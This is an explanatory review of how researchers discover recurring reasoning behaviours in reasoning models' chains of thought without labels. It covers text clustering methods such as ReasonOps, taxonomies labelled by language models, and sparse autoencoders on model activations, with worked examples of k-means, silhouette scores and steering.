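# Unsupervised discovery of reasoning behaviours in large reasoning models

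## What does it mean to discover reasoning behaviours without labels?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The chain of thought for one problem is called a reasoning trace, and it can run to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). A reasoning behaviour is a kind of step that recurs across traces, such as restating the problem, setting a subgoal, checking a number, or dropping one method and trying another.

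Researchers first studied reasoning behaviours by listing them and then looking for examples. In unsupervised discovery, a program first groups the steps of many traces by similarity, without labelled examples, and researchers then look for what the steps in each group have in common. Some methods compare the text of the steps, while others compare the numbers the model computes internally as it writes them. Most of the work uses open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to larger models or other tasks.

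### Where the traces come from

Two training methods produce most of the models in these studies. Both start from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token of ordinary text.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe an unusually clean case. They took a base model of 671 billion parameters and had it write 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for keeping the reasoning between the required markers. The reward r of an attempt then became an "advantage":

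A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation run over the 16 attempts. Suppose four attempts are correct and earn 1, while the other twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the first kind of attempt and lowers it in the second. Nothing in the reward concerns how a trace gets to its answer. Even so, the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote longer and longer traces, and its score on a 2024 American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000.

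Distillation trains a model to imitate traces that another model wrote. Guo and colleagues assembled about 800,000 samples, including some 600,000 reasoning traces with correct answers, and fine-tuned smaller models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on them. The smaller models learned to predict the teacher's next token and received no reward for their own attempts. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the distilled models outperformed small models that the same project trained directly with RL, which may help explain why so many later studies use them.

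This difference matters when inferring behaviours from a trace, because a distilled model may be copying its teacher when it writes "Wait". DeepSeek-R1, one such teacher and the successor to R1-Zero, was itself fine-tuned on filtered traces, some of which people had corrected by hand. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) warn in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that the model's human-sounding habits may owe a good deal to that curation.

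### A short trace

The following trace is invented. The question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 60 are multiples of 2 or of 3.

1. I need to find how many numbers from 1 to 60 are multiples of 2 or of 3.
2. First I will count the multiples of 2, then the multiples of 3, and add the two counts.
3. 60 / 2 = 30 and 60 / 3 = 20, so the total is 50.
4. Let me check this on the numbers 1 to 6: the method gives 3 + 2 = 5, but only 2, 3, 4 and 6 qualify, which is 4.
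5. Wait, I counted 6 twice, so adding the counts will not work.
6. Instead, let me count the numbers that are multiples of neither: in every run of six, only the first and the fifth.
7. There are ten such runs, which makes 20 numbers, and 60 − 20 = 40.
8. So the answer is 40.

Sentence 2 is a plan, sentence 3 a calculation, sentence 4 a check and sentence 6 a change of approach. Sentence 5 is harder to classify because it finishes the check and begins the change of approach, so two careful readers could label it differently.

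### Lists made by hand

The list with the most influence is that of Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They wanted to know why one 3-billion-parameter model gained far more from RL than another of the same size, and they counted four behaviours in the output of each:

- verification, the systematic checking of intermediate results;
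- backtracking, the explicit revision of an approach after an error comes to light;
- subgoal setting, the division of a problem into manageable steps;
- backward chaining, which works from the desired result towards the starting point.

They chose these four because they depart from linear reasoning and are easy to spot, but they say the set is not exhaustive. An LLM judge, a language model that labels text in place of a person, counted the occurrences.

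Other researchers soon adopted the list and changed it. *AALC* (2025), a paper on controlling the length of traces, replaced backward chaining with "enumeration", on the grounds that backward chaining is less relevant to mathematics. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) extended the list to six behaviours, including summarisation. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) kept the original four but needed rules to separate them. It counts a step that finds a failure and then pivots as backtracking, and limits verification to the checking alone. Sentence 5 is ambiguous without this rule, but probably counts as backtracking under it.

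Marjanović and colleagues worked at a coarser scale. They read DeepSeek-R1's traces by hand and found a regular order of stages. A trace opens with a problem definition. The next stage, usually the longest stretch, is a "bloom cycle" in which the model splits the problem up and reaches a first answer. In the "reconstruction cycles" that follow, the model reconsiders that answer, sometimes many times, before making a final decision. In the invented trace, these stages would be sentence 1, sentences 2 and 3, sentences 4 to 7, and sentence 8. The check and the change of approach, which are separate in Gandhi's list, fall in the same stage here.

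A more recent list comes from education. Bloom's taxonomy ranks thinking in six levels: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) used a language model to split traces from seven reasoning models into steps and assign each step a level. Two people labelled 1,633 of the same steps, and their agreement with the language model was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.92 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). This shows that people and a language model can apply the list in the same way, which any clear list would allow, but not that the levels are the natural divisions of a trace. "Creating" was included because it is part of Bloom's taxonomy, and it covered less than 1% of the steps in every model.

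How finely a list divides reasoning steps also affects what researchers find. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted steps into 17 categories within five groups, and said they do not consider this the only correct division. Some results disappeared when they merged the 17 categories into the five groups. For example, the "suggestion" group showed no significant difference between successful and failed traces, although two of its categories, hypothesis generation and the recall of analogies, did differ.

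Three papers give reasons not to fix the list of reasoning behaviours in advance. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) argues that manual inspection is subjective and may miss subtle patterns. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that reasoning behaviours overlap and are hard to label at scale, so earlier work kept returning to the same few, such as reflection and backtracking. *ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) objects that ready-made vocabularies are tailored to the models and subjects for which people devised them. These objections are fair, but without a predefined list, a program may find groups that are real but have nothing to do with reasoning.

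### Activations, directions and steering

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for that token, a vector called an activation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, each activation has 1,536 numbers, so we can picture it as a point in a space with 1,536 dimensions. Tokens that the model processes similarly tend to lie near each other in this space.

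A direction is a vector in that space that researchers take to stand for a concept. They usually find one using labels. To find a direction for checking, they average the activations from steps that someone has marked as checks, then subtract the average from steps that are not checks. The resulting vector points from "not a check" towards "check". This method, called difference of means, works well where the opposites are clear, as with happy and sad text. Zhang and colleagues doubt that it suits reasoning, where the opposite of a check is hard to name. They instead look for directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a learned dictionary.

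Steering changes a model's activations along a direction while the model writes. To strengthen a behaviour, one adds a multiple of the direction v to the activation h, giving h + cv, where c sets the strength. To remove it, one subtracts the part of h that lies along the direction and leaves the rest unchanged. For a direction w of length 1, this gives h − w(w·h). For example, if h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 0), then w·h is 3 and the result is (0, 1). If the model then writes fewer checks, the direction has some causal effect on checking, or at least on sentences that look like checks. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering works best once the model has finished formulating the problem, and that steering too strongly can return the model to its original behaviour.

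### Sorting points into groups

Clustering sorts items into groups by similarity, without labels. The most common method is k-means. The user picks the number of groups, k, and the program places k centres, often at random. It then assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing.

For example, suppose the program has to sort the numbers 1, 2, 3, 8 and 10 into two groups (k = 2), with poorly chosen starting centres at 1 and 2. In the first round, 1 stays alone and the other four numbers go to the second centre, which moves to their average, 5.75. Now 2 and 3 are nearer to the first centre, so they join its group. The centres move to 2 and 9, no number changes group again, and the program stops with {1, 2, 3} and {8, 10}. A bad start can also leave the program stuck with a poor grouping,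 so researchers run it many times from different starts and keep the best result.

K-means always returns k groups, whether or not the data have any. The silhouette score, which the statistician Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987, is one way to judge them. For a single point,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance to the other members of its own group and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. For the number 3, a is the average of 2 and 1, or 1.5, and b is the average of 5 and 7, or 6. So s = (6 − 1.5) / 6 = 0.75. Had the program put 3 with 8 and 10, a and b would change places and s would be −0.75. A score near 1 means that a point sits well inside its group, a score near 0 that it lies on a border, and a negative score that it is probably in the wrong group.

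The average over all five numbers is about 0.77. With k = 3, the best grouping is {1, 2, 3}, {8} and {10}, and the average falls to about 0.46 because a point alone in its group scores 0 by convention. By this score, two groups describe these numbers better than three. But the score doesn't measure whether the groups are meaningful. Reasoning steps that split neatly into those with an equation and those without would score well, though nobody would call these groups behaviours.

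### The pipeline and the choices in it

The methods differ a good deal in technique, but they share five stages: cutting the traces into steps, representing each step as a vector, grouping the vectors, naming the groups, and testing the names.

| Stage | Lee and colleagues | Venhoff and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | Where a sentence opens with a common three-word phrase | At every sentence | At line breaks |
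| Represent | Those three words, through a text encoder | The model's activations, averaged over the sentence | The activation at the line break |
| Group | K-means, 7 groups | Sparse autoencoder with 5 to 15 directions | Sparse autoencoder with 2,048 directions |
| Name | A language model | A language model that reads 200 sentences per group | An LLM judge marks steps as reflection, backtracking or other |
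| Test | LLM judges sort unseen passages | LLM judges, with some human checks | Steering |

People make decisions at each of these stages, starting with where to split the reasoning text into units. Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's line breaks do not reliably match units of thought. Chen and colleagues found more support for splitting at paragraphs, since 82.2% of theirs needed exactly one label. Splitting at sentences instead produced about 1.6 times as many units but left the main patterns broadly the same. This suggests that their list of labels does not depend heavily on the choice of unit, but a poor split could do more harm to an unsupervised method, which has only the units to work with.

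The representation determines which steps can count as similar. Lee and colleagues compare steps only by their opening words, so sentence 4 of the invented trace, which begins "Let me check", joins "let me think" in a group called Initiating. None of their seven groups is for verification, which nearly every hand-made list includes. They also kept only openings that occur in at least 100 traces. They explain that a threshold of 50 let in many phrases that were specific to particular subjects and did not help organise the text. This is sensible, but it means they had an idea of what a behaviour should look like before the grouping began.

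Researchers also choose the number of groups. Lee and colleagues tried every value from 6 to 11 and kept 7, which gave the best agreement with an LLM judge (a kappa of 0.69). Venhoff and colleagues treat the size of the dictionary as the number of reasoning mechanisms they expect a model to have. Their quality score kept rising as they allowed more categories, so they looked for the point where the gains tailed off.

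Old assumptions return most easily when the groups are named. Venhoff and colleagues argue that naming adds no assumptions, since the groups exist before the language model sees them. This is true of which sentences belong to a group, but hardly of how the group is described. Their prompt asks which cognitive function the sentences serve, so even a group formed because its sentences contain numerals would be given one. Their human check helps somewhat, since 14 of the 15 categories for one model matched a label that a person had written. Zhang and colleagues openly reintroduce the familiar list of behaviours at this stage, using judge-made labels for reflection and backtracking to find which of their unlabelled directions correspond to them.

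All three methods are therefore only partly unsupervised. Nobody labels the steps before they are grouped, but human judgement, or that of a language model trained on human writing, still partly determines what counts as a step, what makes two steps alike, how many kinds of step there are and what to call them.

### Three claims

A group that comes through this pipeline may support any of three claims, and it is easy to slide from one to the next.

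The weakest claim is that traces contain this kind of sentence. Most readers would call sentence 4 a check, and counts and agreement between labellers are enough to establish that. Chen and colleagues deliberately claim no more than this, and offer their categories as descriptions of visible text, not of mechanisms inside the model. Even at this level, the absence of such sentences is hard to interpret. Gandhi and colleagues observed that one model, late in training, stopped commenting on its results, such as by noting that a product was too high, but kept trying solutions until it reached the right one. It seems to have kept checking without writing the checks down.

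A second claim is that the model represents this kind of step, meaning that its activations share something whenever it checks a result, regardless of wording. To support this, a direction would have to respond to sentence 4 and to a check with none of the usual phrases, but not to a sentence that opens with "Let me check" and contains no check.

The third claim is that this kind of step helps to produce the answer. In the invented trace, the total changes from 50 to 40 after the check, but the model might have reached 40 without it. Testing this means deleting, altering or suppressing the step and seeing whether the answer changes. A change in the text alone is not enough. In a worked example from Zhang and colleagues, weakening the reflection direction shortened a trace and strengthening it made the trace longer, with more self-checking, but the final answer was the same each time.

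## Can recurring behaviours be found from the text of the traces alone?

Text is the easiest evidence to collect about a reasoning model, because studying it needs only readable traces, not the model's weights or activations. But text alone can establish only the weakest of the three claims in the previous section, that traces contain a certain kind of sentence. Some researchers group short phrases from the traces by similarity, and others ask a language model to read the traces and propose categories.

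### Grouping sentences by their first three words

ReasonOps, a method Lee and colleagues published in May 2026, works on phrases. They applied it to 44,662 traces from 12 reasoning models on 8 benchmarks. The models with listed sizes have 30 to 671 billion parameters, and the benchmarks cover science, programming and general knowledge as well as mathematics. The findings therefore depend less on small models and mathematics problems than most in this field.

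The program reads the first three words of every sentence and keeps an opening if it passes three filters:

- at least 100 traces contain it;
- those traces come from at least three benchmarks;
- all three words are among the 2,000 most common in the traces.

The last two filters keep out phrases about subject matter, such as "the double bond", which is common in chemistry traces but is not a reasoning step. Setting the vocabulary limit anywhere between 1,500 and 3,000 words did not qualitatively change the groups.

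In all, 5,464 openings passed. A sentence that starts with one of them begins a new span, and any other sentence continues the span before it. A small text encoder turns each opening into a vector, and k-means sorts the vectors into seven groups, which Lee and colleagues call operators. K-means counts each opening once, so a phrase found in 100 traces influences the groups as much as one found in 10,000. Labelling a new trace then only requires looking up its openings in a list.

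| Operator | Typical openings | Apparent function |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating | "let me think", "let me check", "let me verify" | Starts a new operation |
| Qualifying | "hmm", "but the problem", "but let me" | Adds a caveat or complication |
| Grounding | "I need to", "the question is", "looking at" | Returns to facts or given information |
| Inferring | "so the answer", "thus final answer", "yes" | Draws a conclusion |
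| Hypothesizing | "alternatively perhaps", "for example if", "so perhaps" | Tries out a tentative case |
| Backtracking | "wait", "wait no", "wait let me" | Signals a possible error |
| Constraining | "we need to", "now we need", "so we need" | States a condition that the answer must meet |

Three sentences in the previous section's invented trace are easy to label. "I need to find" (sentence 1) is Grounding, "Let me check" (sentence 4) is Initiating, and "So the answer" (sentence 8) is Inferring. "Wait, I counted" (sentence 5) looks like Backtracking, but it gets that label only if at least 100 traces contain a sentence that starts with exactly those three words. Otherwise, sentence 5 continues the span that began with "Let me check", and the discovery of the error has no label of its own. If the program skips the numbers that open sentence 3, the first three words it finds are "and so the",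 which don't indicate that the sentence divides 60 by 2.

The method can only find kinds of opening, and some of these seem to reflect incidental wording. "I need to" belongs to Grounding while "we need to" belongs to Constraining, so rewriting sentence 1 with "we" would probably change its operator. Lee and colleagues report that the Kimi models rely heavily on Constraining and the Claude models and Grok-3-Mini on Grounding, but part of that difference may be a preference for one pronoun over another. They also write that their encoder separates "let me think" from "let me verify", yet both phrases ended up in Initiating.

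A labelled trace that they publish shows the same problem. In it, a distilled 70-billion-parameter model looks for the integer roots of x⁴ + 5x³ + 9x² − x − 14 = 0. The sentence "Therefore, the only integer roots are 1 and −2" is labelled Qualifying, although it is a conclusion. The model's statement that it will double-check its calculations is labelled Backtracking, and the recalculation is labelled Grounding, so the labels don't show that a check took place. The trace is also marked incorrect in their data, though 1 and −2 are the only integer roots. This may be an isolated error, but their results on correctness depend on the grading.

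### How distinct are the seven operators?

Lee and colleagues chose the number of groups, seven, by agreement with an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The kappa was 0.69 for seven groups, 0.61 for eight and 0.65 for nine. Because agreement falls and then rises again, there is little reason to think that reasoning naturally has seven operators. A later section discusses whether such clusters exist in the model or come from the method.

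They then gave three LLM judges the name, description and twelve typical openings of each operator, and asked them to sort 350 spans. The judges chose the right operator for 70 to 76% of the spans, against 14% by chance. This is a good result, but every span begins with one of the openings that define the operators, so the judges could have sorted many of them correctly by matching phrases. One of the judges was also the model used to help choose the number of groups.

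They also tested the names by having a language model name and describe the groups 30 times, each time from different example spans. Descriptions of the same operator had a median similarity of 0.66, against 0.47 for descriptions of different operators. However, when the model described groups of randomly chosen spans, the similarity was still 0.57. About half of the apparent consistency therefore arises even when the spans in a group have no common content. Backtracking had the most stable description and Grounding the least.

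### Backtracking that rarely changes course

The Backtracking operator is a good test of how accurately an operator's name describes what the model is doing. Lee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 1,294 Backtracking events in traces from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and judge how much the reasoning model was rethinking in each. The reasoning model re-checked a single calculation, fact or claim in 85.4% of the events, reopened one case or branch of the problem in 12.8%, and switched strategy in 1.6%.

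Gandhi and colleagues defined backtracking as revising an approach after an error is detected. By that definition, most of these events are closer to verification, so the operator's name is misleading. Sentence 5 of the invented trace would belong to the 1.6% because it leads to a new method.

The judge also found a change of strategy in only 1.6% of 192 events for the Hypothesizing operator, which includes the opening "alternatively". This makes it less likely that models are announcing changes of strategy with that word instead. All of these events come from GPQA, so the figures may differ for long mathematical problems, where there are more methods to choose from.

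### Operators and correct answers

Lee and colleagues report most of their predictions as an AUC (area under the curve), which measures how well a score separates two kinds of item. For correct and incorrect traces, it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct trace scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For example, if two correct traces score 40 and 20 and two incorrect ones score 30 and 10, the correct trace scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

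They call the operators Initiating, Inferring, Constraining and Grounding "committal", because these advance the solution, and the other three "reflective". One of their scores is the share of committal spans minus the share of reflective ones. On easy problems, which more than two thirds of the models solved, this score averaged 44.2 percentage points in correct traces and 7.5 in incorrect ones, with an AUC of 0.76. On hard problems, which fewer than a third solved, it averaged 30.4 in correct traces and 34.9 in incorrect ones, and the AUC of 0.48 was no better than chance.

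They take this to mean that reflection hurts on easy problems and may help on hard ones. The claim about easy problems goes beyond the evidence. A model that is struggling with an easy problem has more reason to write "hmm" and "wait", so the hesitation could be a result of the difficulty rather than its cause. The claim about hard problems depends on a narrower comparison, in which incorrect traces favoured Inferring over Hypothesizing towards the end by up to 6.6 points more than correct ones did. This could mean that considering alternatives helps, or only that a model without a solution eventually writes down a conclusion anyway.

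The order of the operators gives a stronger result. A small network was trained to predict whether an attempt was correct from its sequence of operator labels alone. When comparing attempts at the same problem, the network reached an AUC of 0.70 over six benchmarks and 0.80 on AIME, an American mathematics competition. With only the first half of each trace, it reached 0.66. Counting the spans that begin with "wait" gave 0.60, and asking the model that wrote the trace to judge its own work gave 0.51.

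A second classifier, given the labels plus 8,000 features from the opening phrases, did no better than the network given only the labels. So for this purpose, the seven labels keep most of the relevant information in thousands of phrases. This is probably the best evidence that the operators are useful.

One weakness of the comparison is that a classifier could score well by recognising the style of a strong model, without detecting anything about the quality of a particular attempt. The attempts at each problem come from all 12 models, some of which are surely stronger than others. Lee and colleagues used different problems for training and testing, but the same models appear in both.

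A model can be recognised by its style. Using the operator statistics and the 8,000 phrase features together, a classifier correctly identified which model had produced a trace 79.9% of the time, against 8.3% by chance. Lee and colleagues call this a reasoning fingerprint, but because the phrase features were included, it may largely reflect wording.

The classifier mistook traces from one distilled DeepSeek model for those of another 41% of the time, and made the reverse mistake 29% of the time. One model started from a Llama base model and the other from a Qwen base model, but both were trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1. This fits the concern that a distilled model's phrasing comes from its teacher.

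### Asking a language model for the categories

Three words give little information about a step. A language model can instead read the whole step, or the whole trace, and describe what the step does. Researchers have built taxonomies from these descriptions in several ways.

Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, used the simplest procedure. They cut 100 mathematics traces from two models into 6,897 steps and asked GPT-4o-mini to label each step, without giving it a list of labels to choose from. It produced 162 different labels for one model's steps and 179 for the other's. They then merged labels with similar meanings by hand until they had 13 types, including problem restatement, definition recall, exploration and verification.

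Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The CoT Encyclopedia*, automated the merging. The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads each trace and lists criteria on which reasoning can differ, each with two opposite values, such as "top-down" and "bottom-up".
2. An encoder turns each criterion into a vector.
3. A program merges the two most similar criteria, then the next most similar, and so on. The silhouette score decides how many groups to keep, and the most central criterion stands for each group.
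4. GPT-4o writes a rubric that explains the two values of each remaining criterion.
5. GPT-4o uses the rubrics to assign every trace one value per criterion, and writes a report on the pattern.

This reduced 4,057 criteria, drawn from three 32-billion-parameter models on three benchmarks, to six. They include whether the reasoning is inductive or deductive, develops ideas in sequence or in parallel, and is focused or broad in scope. These criteria describe the style of an entire trace. The invented trace might be classified as deductive, sequential and focused, but that description would not reflect the discovery of an error halfway through.

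*Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are* (Chen, Mao et al., 2025) compares two models at a time, starting with an empty taxonomy. A labeller, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, reads one trace from each model on the same question and writes down features that distinguish them. Its prompts refer to the models only by code names, so it cannot use prior knowledge about them. The labeller then marks the features in other traces, and a simple classifier learns to predict the source model from those marks. Whenever the classifier gets a new pair wrong, the labeller reads the pair and adds features that separate the two traces. The process ends after 20 consecutive rounds with no additions, or at a limit on the number of samples.

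On 24,444 traces from 12 open models, the classifier told two models apart with 80 to 100% accuracy when they differed greatly in size, base model or specialism. It was less accurate with models of similar size. In the comparisons by size, it beat a classifier that used Gandhi and colleagues' four behaviours by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On one set of mathematics problems, however, the four-behaviour classifier did about as well at telling mid-sized Qwen models from the largest one. Much of what a fixed list of behaviours misses may therefore lie outside mathematics.

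Because this design looks for differences between models, it can miss recurring behaviours that the models share. If two models check their work equally often, the labeller has no reason to mention checking. Chen, Mao and colleagues also point out that the process can stop before it has found all the differences between two models, so the taxonomy may be incomplete even for that pair.

### How much comes from the labeller?

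All of these procedures start with some prior knowledge of reasoning, because the labeller was trained on a great deal of text about it, and the prompts add more. Chen, Mao and colleagues give their labeller an empty taxonomy, but their prompt mentions verification, backtracking, backward chaining and sub-goal setting as examples of reasoning behaviours. These are exactly Gandhi and colleagues' four behaviours. Chen, Mao and colleagues also tell the labeller not to limit itself to known categories, but if verification then appears in the taxonomy, we can't tell whether the method discovered it or took it from the prompt.

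The same taxonomy does contain entries that few people would have thought to include. Seed-Coder, whose reasoning training used only programming tasks, tackled 20% of the mathematics problems in one test by writing a Python function. A general model of the same size used code on 2%, and only where the question itself contained some. Another model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, kept re-reading the instructions for formatting its answer. Chen, Mao and colleagues plausibly suggest that it does this because, in RL, a correct answer is rewarded only if a program can extract it from the text. These discoveries are the strongest argument for leaving the list of behaviours open.

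The labeller seems to have more influence in *The CoT Encyclopedia*. The prompt requires every criterion to be a contrast between two patterns, such as "concrete" against "abstract", so the taxonomy will consist of opposites whatever the traces contain. Lee, Kim and colleagues also ran the procedure on two Qwen models that are not reasoning models, and the criteria closely resembled the earlier ones. When they switched to safety benchmarks, new criteria appeared, such as whether a response evaluates the moral side of a request or only the technical one. They conclude that the benchmark shapes the criteria more than the model's output does. This is a serious problem for a method meant to reveal how particular models reason, because GPT-4o may largely be describing the ways one could approach a given type of question.

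In their human evaluation, four people each read 25 responses and accepted 92 to 97% of the new criteria and analyses as reasonable, against 51% for analyses that used Gandhi and colleagues' behaviours. This evidence is not conclusive, because a description can be reasonable without being the right one, and with only one rater per response we cannot tell whether people would agree.

The comparison with the older list is also doubtful. According to the labels, verification occurred in only 25 to 30% of responses and backward chaining in about 70%. These figures are hard to believe for models that habitually re-examine their answers. The raters may have been rejecting poor labelling, in which case the low score is weak evidence against the list itself.

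Merging the labels by hand also introduces human judgement. Belkhiter and colleagues put the label "confirmation" under verification for one model and under "self-talk" for the other. They may have had good reasons, since the same word can cover different steps, but someone else could easily have merged the labels differently.

They also measured how consistently language models apply the finished list. GPT-4o-mini agreed well with itself when it labelled the same 1,000 steps five times (a kappa of 0.78). Its kappa was 0.60 with the larger GPT-4o, and 0.46 and 0.39 with two open models. Nobody compared these labels with human readers' labels, although Zoumpoulidi and colleagues made that comparison for Bloom's six levels.

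Results are more consistent when a procedure is repeated with the same labeller. Chen, Mao and colleagues built their taxonomy for one pair of models five times, with a different random seed each time. The runs produced 93 features, which fell into 17 themes, and most of the themes appeared in at least four runs. So the result does not depend much on chance, but they say they have not explored whether it depends on the labeller.

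### What can the categories do?

A taxonomy could earn its place by being useful, even if its categories are partly the labeller's invention. Belkhiter and colleagues use theirs to stop models from writing more than they need. By asking for an answer after every step, they found that models first reached the correct one after about a third of the steps on average, counting only traces that ended correctly. Before that point, steps that restate the problem or recall a definition were common. Afterwards, verification and final conclusions took over. They therefore track the ratio

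R = C / (C + E),

where C is the number of restatement and recall steps so far and E the number of verification and conclusion steps. When R stays below a chosen threshold for five steps in a row, the program stops the trace and asks for the answer.

On standard benchmarks this cut tokens by 20 to 50% with little loss of accuracy. On BeyondAIME, a harder set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 4 to 14 percentage points. The invented trace shows how stopping early can go wrong. R falls from 1 to 0.5 at sentence 4, where the model checks a total that turns out to be false, and the correct answer comes three sentences later. A rule that triggered sooner would have stopped at sentence 4 with the wrong answer, 50.

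Belkhiter and colleagues also tried limiting the number of tokens in proportion to the average length of a trace. This did about as well as using the step types, and was better by at most 2 to 4 points. Using the step types has the practical advantage of not requiring the average length beforehand. But the savings are weak evidence that the 13 categories capture something important about reasoning, since a rule that ignores them can save as much.

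Two of the projects tried to improve answers by changing how a model reasons. Lee, Kim and colleagues predicted the best strategy for each question and told the model to follow it. They report gains of 2.5 to 8.3% across five benchmarks. The experiment concentrated on questions that the model had failed at first, where a second attempt can only help. Asking again with no instruction corrected 10.1 to 46.7% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, while asking again with a strategy chosen for the question corrected 17.5 to 68.5%. The strategies seem to help, but many of the corrections come from just asking again.

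It is also unclear whether the models followed the instructions while reasoning. Chen, Mao and colleagues asked a range of open models to begin their reasoning with a given sentence, and only two did so more than half the time. QwQ-32B, one of the three models in the strategy experiment, tended to put the sentence at the start of its final answer.

They therefore edited the reasoning itself. Each model summarised its own trace as a list of steps, added steps associated with correct answers or removed those associated with errors, and expanded the list into a new trace. On GPQA this raised the accuracy of three small Qwen models by 3.3 to 5.7%. Traces expanded from unedited summaries did worse, so the gain did not come from summarising alone. For a fourth model, with 1.7 billion parameters, summarising lowered accuracy so much that even the edited traces scored below the originals.

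The categories can also show the effects of training. Lee, Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with RL on mathematics problems, once with multiple-choice options and once without. The question format produced differences of up to 1.58 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation; 0.2 is considered small and 0.8 large. The model trained without options wrote "wait" 8.76 times per answer, against 1.89 for the other.

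Changing the subject from mathematics to general knowledge had much less effect. They describe the values as consistently below 0.2, although their table lists 0.37 and 0.44 for one benchmark. But the percentages beside those two values differ by only one to three points, and all the statistics in that set are identical to a set in another table, which compares two different models. This looks like a copying error and probably doesn't affect the conclusion.

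### Which developers show the raw trace?

All of these methods need the text that the model actually wrote. Anyone who runs a model with open weights can read everything it writes. Such models include DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, NVIDIA's Nemotron and OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how companies that host the gpt-oss models should pass on the raw trace.

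The leading closed models do not expose their raw traces. The same guide notes that OpenAI's own hosted models do not offer the raw chain of thought. OpenAI describes the reasoning tokens as internal in its current documentation, which recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning tasks. Anthropic's 2026 documentation states that users see a summary, "never the raw chain of thought", and many of its models omit even the summary unless the user asks for it. Outside researchers therefore cannot apply text methods properly to the most capable models, though the developers could.

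In ReasonOps, Lee and colleagues describe all 12 of their models as exposing raw traces, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the October 2025 version of Anthropic's *extended thinking* page says that the interface for Claude 4 models returns a summary of the full thinking. At least the longer Claude traces in their data are therefore probably summaries. A summary may well drop the false starts and the "wait"s, and its sentence openings come from the summariser. The heavy use of Grounding in both Claude models could therefore be a habit of the summariser.

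## How does a sparse autoencoder find behaviours in a model's activations?

Text methods can sort steps only by their wording or by a language model's description of them. Activations may reveal more, because they are part of the computation that produced each step, but they are hard to interpret directly because few of their numbers mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes each activation as a combination of a few features, each with a direction and a strength. Researchers then try to work out what each feature stands for.

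### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths z, one for each feature. The decoder uses those strengths to build x̂, an approximation of the original activation:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive strength. Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, sums the results and adds a fixed offset, b_dec. Training sets both matrices and both offsets.

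The approximation should be close to the original, but it should also use few features. Otherwise the network could mix hundreds of features for every activation, and no single one would need a clear meaning. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, give the usual loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second term penalises the strengths, with weight λ.

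This penalty switches weak features off, but it also makes the remaining strengths too small. A simpler rule, from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), avoids the problem by keeping the K largest strengths and setting the rest to zero. The loss then needs only its first term. SAEs with this rule are called Top-K SAEs.

### A small example

Suppose that each activation has only two numbers and that the SAE has three features, with these directions:

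d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8)

To simplify the arithmetic, we set both offsets to zero, use the decoder's directions in the encoder, and set K to 1. We then calculate a feature's strength by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results. For the activation (3, 4), feature 3 has strength 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

| Activation | Strengths of features 1, 2 and 3 | Feature kept | Approximation | Squared error |
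|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3, 4, 5 | 3 | (3, 4) | 0 |
| (4, 1) | 4, 1, 3.2 | 1 | (4, 0) | 1 |
| (0.5, 3) | 0.5, 3, 2.7 | 2 | (0, 3) | 0.25 |

Training would now adjust the directions to reduce the errors, for example by turning d₁ slightly towards (4, 1). Over many activations, the directions settle where they rebuild the data best.

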